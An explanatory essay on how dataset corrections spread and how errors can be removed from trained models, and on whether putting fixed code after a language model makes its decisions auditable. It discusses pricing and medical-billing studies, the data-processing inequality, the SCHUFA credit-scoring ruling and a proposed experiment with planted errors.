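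Readers often don't know which version of miniF2F a paper used. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reported in June 2026 that several versions were in wide use, some with undocumented corrections, and that papers often failed to say which one they had used. The five versions they named did not include the November 2025 correction. This is weak evidence that few people had switched to it, since the list gave only examples and the correction was recent. Nobody can count how many people switched unless papers state the version they used.

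Several rival corrections of the same dataset can also exist at once. CoNLL-03 is a set of news articles used to test software that recognises names. *CoNLL#* (2024) had to settle disagreements between three earlier corrections of the test articles before adding its own corrections. *CleanCoNLL* (2023) is another correction, and it notes that two datasets are both called CoNLL++, one a corrected test set and the other a collection of newer articles.

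Old copies of a dataset can still do harm after the original is corrected. BIRD's developers updated part of their database-query benchmark in November 2025 and changed 475 stored queries. *SALUS* (2026) examined the 109 cases in which the question was the same but the old and new queries gave different results. The old query was wrong in all 109, so anyone who still tests models on the earlier copy marks right answers to those questions as wrong.

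Dataset hosts can make such mistakes less likely. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that they assign a new version number whenever a file changes and show any withdrawal notice where people would download the data. It adds that researchers often keep using datasets after their creators have withdrawn them. Old versions of the image collection described in *MONET* (2026) will stay online so that others can repeat past experiments, but only the newest version will receive corrections.

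How a paper cites a dataset affects whether readers find the corrected version. *Two preregistered datasets on production-type labelling in the ENTSO-E Transparency Platform* (2026) explains that the archive Zenodo issues two kinds of permanent identifier, one that always leads to the same version and one that always leads to the newest. If a paper gives only the first, readers will reach the uncorrected data, and if it gives only the second, they can't tell which version the researchers used. Citing both identifiers solves both problems.

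### A trained model has no row to correct

Suppose a model has trained on the fence-post question with 12 as the answer, and a developer then discovers that the answer should be 13. Correcting the answer key doesn't change the model, because training has already adjusted its parameters, and no single parameter contains the answer "12".

The most thorough remedy is to correct the data and retrain the model from a point before it learned the error. Zhu and Kang's results on BIRD suggest that this can be worthwhile, but their dataset was small. If the error was in the pretraining data, the developer has to pay for the whole training run again.

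Retraining also may not remove an error if uncorrected copies remain in the training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked a public legal dataset used to train models for passages of EU law that the EU had officially corrected. The dataset still had the uncorrected wording in 1,989 of 2,082 cases (95.5%). In one, the French text of a directive requires companies to keep records for at least one year, but the corrected text requires two. In a separate search of web pages collected for training, Gracia found 124 officially corrected errors still present, 113 of them on sites not run by the EU. A developer who corrected the legal dataset would still need to find those copies.

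Further training on the corrected item is cheaper, but the model may learn nothing from it. If the model now always answers 12, none of its 16 attempts will match the new key, so there will be no right answer to reward. If it still answers 13 once in a hundred attempts, only about 15% of the groups of 16 will contain a right answer (1 − 0.99^16). The developer could instead train it to imitate a written solution. That may fix this question but not a similar one about lamp posts, and it may disturb answers that were right, so the developer has to test similar questions and ones the model previously got right.

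Filtering uses separate software to check the model's answers and block or replace those known to be wrong, without changing the model itself. It needs few resources and works immediately, but it catches only errors that someone has listed, and only in wordings that the filter recognises. People who run their own copy of an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

Gracia tested a fourth remedy, giving the model the correction along with the question, but did not compare the other three. Five models answered from memory 59 questions about passages that had been corrected. When an answer matched one of the two versions, it matched the uncorrected one 45% of the time, and only one of the 295 answers said that the model didn't know. Gracia then showed the models both versions. Without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. With each version's date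 and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, chose it 65% of the time.

For a known error in a document, supplying the labelled correction therefore looks like the best first response, provided that software can find the correction for each question. The test was easy, since the prompt said that one version came from a correction. The models were not the strongest available, and another AI model did nearly all of the judging. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses. The study did not show that the wrong answers came from the datasets it examined, so correcting those datasets might not change the answers.

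None of these remedies changes what the model has already written. If it filled in 10,000 rows before it was fixed, the wrong ones are still in the table, and the company can tell which rows to recheck only if it stored the model's version with each one.

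## Does a deterministic downstream make the system auditable?

Several groups that put fixed code after a model say this makes the system's decisions auditable. Fixed code helps an auditor trace how the system reached a result, but it is much less help in checking whether the result is right.

### The case for the claim

Trooskens and colleagues have a model write a program once and then keep the model out of the steps that make decisions. Before anyone uses the program, other software scans it for security flaws and coding errors, runs it on test data and compares its output with known answers. In a test on 400 tasks, the last check rejected 16 programs that ran without errors but gave wrong answers. Once a program is in use, the same input always takes the same path through code that people can read and test. If accuracy drops, the developers can look for the faulty part and replace only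 that.

In the tourism pricing system, Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to rules maintained by managers who can't program. A model turns each pricing policy into a tree of conditions in ordinary language, such as season or group size, and every route through the tree ends in exactly one price. Managers can read and edit the tree before they publish it. For each order, a model chooses a route and cites the words in the order that support it, and fixed code computes the total. Staff can override the route, the tree or the list of items, and the system logs their changes.

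Microsoft limits the model's role further. The shift logs already contain the values for more than half of the summary fields, so ordinary code copies those and the model makes only the judgments. The software links each judgment to the original log entry by number. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

Put as an argument, the claim is:

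1. The same input always gives the same decision.
2. People can read the rules that lead from the input to the decision.
3. So people can explain every decision and check it.

Both premises have limits. Trooskens and colleagues claim perfect repeatability only for the fixed code, not for any model it calls. Harikumar's *PlanCompiler* (2026) makes the same distinction for a system in which a model picks steps from a fixed list and software assembles them into a program. The assembly is deterministic, but the model may pick different steps when it gets the same request again. The programs in the tests by Trooskens and colleagues had an average complexity score of 23.8, compared with 8 for code that people write. The score counts the independent paths through a program, so an auditor reading the rules has more to follow.

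The larger problem is that "input" in the first premise means only the row in the payments table, while an auditor checking a decision also needs to know whether that row matches the invoice.

### Repeating, tracing and checking

An auditor who looks into the €7,480 payment for the two desks may want to do three different things.

| Task | What the auditor needs | What fixed code contributes |
|---|---|---|
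| Repeat the result | The row, the program version and the list of approved suppliers from that night | The same payment every time |
| Trace the result to its inputs and rules | A record linking the payment to the row and the rule | Short, readable steps, if the company kept the record |
| Check the inputs against the source | The scan, and someone or something to read it | Nothing |

Rerunning the program is useful because it confirms that nobody changed the payment amount by hand afterwards. But it doesn't show whether the amount was correct, because the program would reproduce a correct amount just as reliably as an incorrect one.

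Tracing a decision depends on what the company stored. In the drug-approval example by Trooskens and colleagues, the code approves the drug if the diabetes field is true, or if the patient's body mass index is at least 30 and an earlier treatment has failed. The code returns a reason with each decision, but the log entry contains only the decision and the version of the rules. Unless another part of the software keeps the reason and the extracted values, an auditor can't tell which condition an approved patient met.

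Readable rules can still expose mistakes, and the same example appears to contain one. Its specification requires a check that the body mass index is between 10 and 100, but the code printed beside it checks only the blood-sugar figure. If a model stored an index of 27.0 as 270, and an earlier treatment had failed, this code would approve the drug. The missing check could be in the extraction step, which isn't shown, but anyone who compares the specification with the code would know to look for it there. Nobody could make that comparison if a language model decided each case from a general instruction.

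Neither listing helps if the model misreads the chart and wrongly sets the diabetes field to true, because the approval then traces to a correct line of code. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that a schema can't detect an invented value of the right type. They recommend monitoring for such values in use but did not measure how often they occur over a long period.

In the invoice test, fixed code added little to reading accuracy. The compiled program, which still called a model to read the invoices, got 80.0% of key fields right, the same as using the model directly. On the individual lines of each invoice, it scored 80.4%, compared with 74.5% for the model used directly. The pattern-matching program was deterministic from start to finish but did far worse on key fields.

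The tourism company's results are similar. Zhang and colleagues report no "fatal numeric errors" in 2,598 prices, meaning no wrong units, faulty sums or prices that appear in no verified policy. But only 2,214 of the unit prices (85.2%) matched the company's records. If a group of 20 qualifies for a €6 ticket and the model picks the route that ends in €8, the code correctly multiplies 20 by 8 and charges €160 instead of €120. An error like this would be counted among the 384 mismatches but not as a fatal numeric error.

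Some of the 384 may not be model errors, since certain discounts require proof, such as a military ID, that the order doesn't mention. On the other hand, the researchers measured accuracy on an easier subset, leaving out orders in which staff changed the items or the tree and orders whose dates or group size differed from the company's records. The fixed code did narrow the search for errors, because every mismatch lay in the extracted facts or the choice of route. Staff who notice a wrong route can correct it with one click.

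Auditing doesn't require determinism, either. Because companies keep their invoices, accountants can audit clerks' work even though a clerk may treat the same invoice differently on different days.

### Why better rules cannot restore a lost fact

Suppose the furniture supplier sends a second invoice that really is for €7,480. Its row has the same supplier, total and currency as the row from the misread invoice. A program that reads only those fields must treat the two rows alike, so any rule that blocks the wrong payment also blocks the right one.

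Information theory has a general version of this point, called the data-processing inequality. The mutual information between two things, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If software computes a decision only from the artifact, then

I(truth; decision) ≤ I(truth; artifact)

Suppose half of all patients have diabetes and the model gets the diabetes field wrong for 10% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Without the field, the uncertainty about whether a patient has diabetes is 1 bit. The field reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the field carries 0.53 bits of information. No later calculation that uses only this field can increase that figure or tell who has diabetes with more than 90% accuracy. The same limits apply to a program that makes random choices unrelated to the patient, so they are no reason to prefer a random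 program to a deterministic one.

Defenders of fixed code can reply that rules often do catch wrong inputs, and they are right when the rules use other data. If the payment program also reads the company's purchase order for two desks at €740, the two rows no longer look alike to it. The limit becomes

I(truth; decision) ≤ I(truth; artifact and purchase order)

and the right-hand side can be much larger. A pharmacy's records could likewise contradict a wrong diabetes field, and the public contract database could have exposed the false $34 million values at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Sometimes the second piece of evidence is already in the artifact, as with a budget table that includes its own totals.

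Comparing entries with a second record can catch errors only in entries that have one. If 20 of 1,000 invoices have a wrong total and the company has accurate purchase orders for 80% of its invoices, the comparison will find about 16 errors and miss the other four. Its usefulness also depends on where the second record came from. If staff copied the purchase order from a model's reading of the supplier's quote, both records may contain the same mistake.

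A clerk or a second model could make the same comparison. Fixed code is a good choice because it checks every record at little expense, but any of them can detect the error only because there is a purchase order to compare against.

### What fixed code makes easier, and what it hides

Fixed code lets an auditor change one input and see whether the decision changes. For example, the code might approve a drug for a patient whose record lists diabetes, a body mass index of 34 and a failed earlier treatment. If the auditor sets the diabetes field to false and the code still approves the drug, a mistake in that field alone would not affect the decision. For a patient with an index of 27, the same change turns the approval into a refusal, so the auditor should read that patient's chart. Software can run this test on thousands of approvals and pick out the fields worth checking, although it will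 miss some cases in which two fields are wrong. The test is less reliable if a language model makes the decision, because the answer may change by chance.

Running two versions of the rules on the same stored inputs is equally simple. It shows every decision that a change would affect, if the company kept the inputs and not just the decisions.

A fault in fixed code also needs only one repair. While developing PlanCompiler, Harikumar found that the model could leave out the direction of a sort. The program then used its default direction, so a request for the largest values first could produce the smallest first without an error message. Harikumar changed the software to reject any plan that omits the direction. A plan that gives the wrong direction still passes, because the software checks only that the setting is present.

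A faulty rule, however, affects every case it covers, as with the 15,000 households that wrongly received the heating grant. Clerks working separately would probably have made fewer identical mistakes, but their mistakes would also have been harder to find and correct. Fixed code therefore seems better on this point, as long as someone tests it against the intended rule.

Storing one value also removes any disagreement between the model's readings. Suppose a model reads the smudged digit on the invoice five times and answers 7 three times and 1 twice. Trooskens and colleagues measure repeatability with entropy, which is zero when every run gives the same output:

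H = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all the different outputs)

where *p* is the share of runs that give each output. For the five readings, H is 0.97 bits, a sign that the digit is doubtful. Once the company has stored the 7, the payment program can run 1,000 times with an entropy of zero. A developer who reports that zero has measured the program, not the reading. The loss is modest, since repeated readings often agree on the same wrong value, and a company can avoid it by storing all five.

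People may also trust exact-looking numbers more than they should. A manager who hears that a pricing system made no fatal numeric errors could easily assume that the prices were right. There is little direct evidence of how fixed rules affect auditors' trust, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### A billing checker that must quote its evidence

One way to make checking easier is to require the model to quote the source. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, describe software that decides whether a doctor's notes support the services on a bill. It works in five steps:

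1. Code finds the version of the fee catalogue that applied on the treatment date. If it doesn't find exactly one, it returns "not evaluable" and never calls the model.
2. Code looks up each service, adds up the quantities, and checks the maximum number and any forbidden combinations.
3. For each service with a rule, the model reads the notes and answers that they support the claim, contradict it or lack required information.
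4. Code searches the notes for the model's quotations. If the model answered "support" or "contradict" but none of its quotations appears word for word, the code replaces the answer with "incomplete".
5. Code sets the overall result. It rejects the bill if there is any contradiction or broken rule. Otherwise it returns "not evaluable" if a rule or an assessment is missing, and "insufficient documentation" if the notes lack something. It accepts only a bill with none of these problems.

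The fourth step makes the system abstain when the model provides no usable evidence. The first two make some decisions very easy to explain. For example, the code rejects a test bill for three blood samples on 7 November 2024 because the catalogue at the time allowed only two, although the 2025 catalogue allows three.

The researchers tested the system on 36 short invented cases in German and an invented catalogue of 14 services. They used four open-weight models and ran each case with the full system, with the system without the catalogue's lists of required details, and with a single prompt in which the model received everything and decided alone. A false acceptance is a bill that the software wrongly accepted.

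| Model | Correct, full system | Correct, without required details | Correct, single prompt | False acceptances, full system | False acceptances, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 31 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 20 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 31 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

The full system did not make the models more accurate overall. It got 111 of 144 results right, compared with 118 for the single prompt. Each model ran only once, so a difference of one case, as with Qwen3 14B, is not evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

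The fall in false acceptances is more encouraging. Of the 27 bills that should not have passed, MedGemma accepted 14 when it decided alone and five within the system. Across the four models, the total fell from 16 to six, though nearly all of the drop came from MedGemma. An insurer might tolerate some extra unresolved bills in return for fewer wrong payments.

In one case, a bill used the code I1, which is not in the catalogue. Given the single prompt, Qwen3 14B marked that item as having no applicable rule but still accepted the whole bill. The full system can't produce this inconsistency, because code derives the result from the separate entries.

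The requirement to quote changed 21 answers to "incomplete" across the two versions of the system that used it, and 19 of those answers had been right. In one case, according to the notes, the doctor had not carried out an examination. Gemma's answer that the notes contradicted the claim was correct but included no quotation, so the system returned "not evaluable" instead of rejecting the bill.

The requirement is also easy to satisfy with poor evidence. The code tests only whether the quoted text occurs in the notes, so a single matching letter is enough. Hölter and colleagues did not score whether the quotations were relevant. A quotation therefore gives an auditor a place to start reading, but the model can quote the notes accurately and still give a wrong answer.

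The lists of required details helped all four models recognise missing information. Gemma recognised 13 of 14 such items with the lists and seven without them, while MedGemma recognised five with them and none without. This benefit came from clearer instructions, not from fixed code. Two of the models still got more whole cases right without the lists.

Claude Fable 5 drafted the cases and the reference verdicts, which two of the researchers then edited, so some verdicts may reflect one model's reading of ambiguous rules. The catalogue was also small enough to fit in a single prompt, and looking up the rule in code might have a larger advantage with thousands of real fees. Most importantly for the claim about auditability, no human auditor took part. The researchers show that the system produces records a person could inspect, but not that anyone finds more errors by inspecting them.

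### When the score counts as the decision

EU law has dealt with a similar division of work, in which one company produces a value and another applies a rule to it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies this score to banks. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

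The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. In case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide whether producing a score can be such a decision or only prepares for one. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) holds that producing the score is itself such a decision when the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit. A German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

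The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain the score. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who scores below 90 and an applicant scores 88. The refusal is deterministic and can be traced to one line of code, but the bank can't tell the applicant why the score was 88 or whether the data behind it were right.

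When a score counts as a decision, the agency may produce it only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Such a law must require measures to correct inaccurate data and keep the risk of errors low. This goes further than requiring the agency to explain the logic, because it also covers the inputs.

The SCHUFA case concerned a statistical prediction, not a language model, but the same reasoning would probably cover a supplier whose model labels people "high risk" if the supplier's customers nearly always follow the label. It would not cover a misread invoice between two companies, because that isn't a decision about a person.

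Regulators have since applied the judgment. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian case from September 2025, in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. The regulator found that no person had been involved. It barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring that customer for automated decisions without their consent. It accepted the supplier's own automated check as necessary for the contract but reprimanded the supplier for explaining too little. The same month, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated rejections of credit card applications.

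German courts have disagreed about how much a person must prove. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, some regional courts inferred from the score's commercial use that it had a determining role, while higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich demanded specific evidence about the individual decision. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside four judgments on 21 October 2026 and sent the cases back. SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose more for now, but the court made it easier for consumers to prove their case. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the right to details still depends on whether the company using the score relied decisively on it. Much of the evidence for that is probably in the company's records, which the applicant can't see.

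### Measuring auditability with planted errors

None of these groups tested whether people find more errors when fixed code makes the decision. Researchers could test this by giving auditors records with known errors and counting how many they find.

An experiment to test whether deterministic downstream code makes a system easier to audit would need four groups of auditors, to separate the effect of the code from that of better evidence. Two groups would audit decisions made by a language model, and the other two would audit decisions made by fixed code. One group of each kind would also see a quotation from the source beside every value. All the auditors could open the original documents, and the software would log whether they did.

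Each auditor might get 200 records, which at two minutes each is about a day's work. The researchers would plant ten errors without telling the auditors how many there were:

- four misread values
- two values taken from the wrong place in the document, with a genuine but irrelevant quotation
- two documents with no record
- two faults in the written rules, which the model or the code then applies

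They would measure what share of each kind the auditors found, how many correct records they wrongly flagged, how long they took, and whether they identified the right cause. An auditor who reports a wrong payment but blames the payment program does not yet know what to repair.

The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose quotations raise the share of errors found from 40% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two groups, the researchers would need about 97 planted errors in each, if every error were an independent test. But a careful auditor finds many errors and a careless one finds few, so the number has to be multiplied by

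1 + (errors per auditor − 1) × correlation between errors seen by the same auditor

With ten errors per auditor and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs about 184 errors, or 19 auditors, for a total of 76 auditors. Separate results for each kind of error would need more.

If auditors found more misread values with fixed code even when they had no quotations, that would support the broad claim about auditability. If the information argument is right, fixed code should help auditors find faulty rules and identify causes, but their success with misread values should depend on how easily they can consult the source. The values with irrelevant quotations would test a possible drawback of the billing system's approach, which is that quotations discourage auditors from opening the document. This would be happening if auditors who saw quotations missed more of these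 errors than auditors who saw none.
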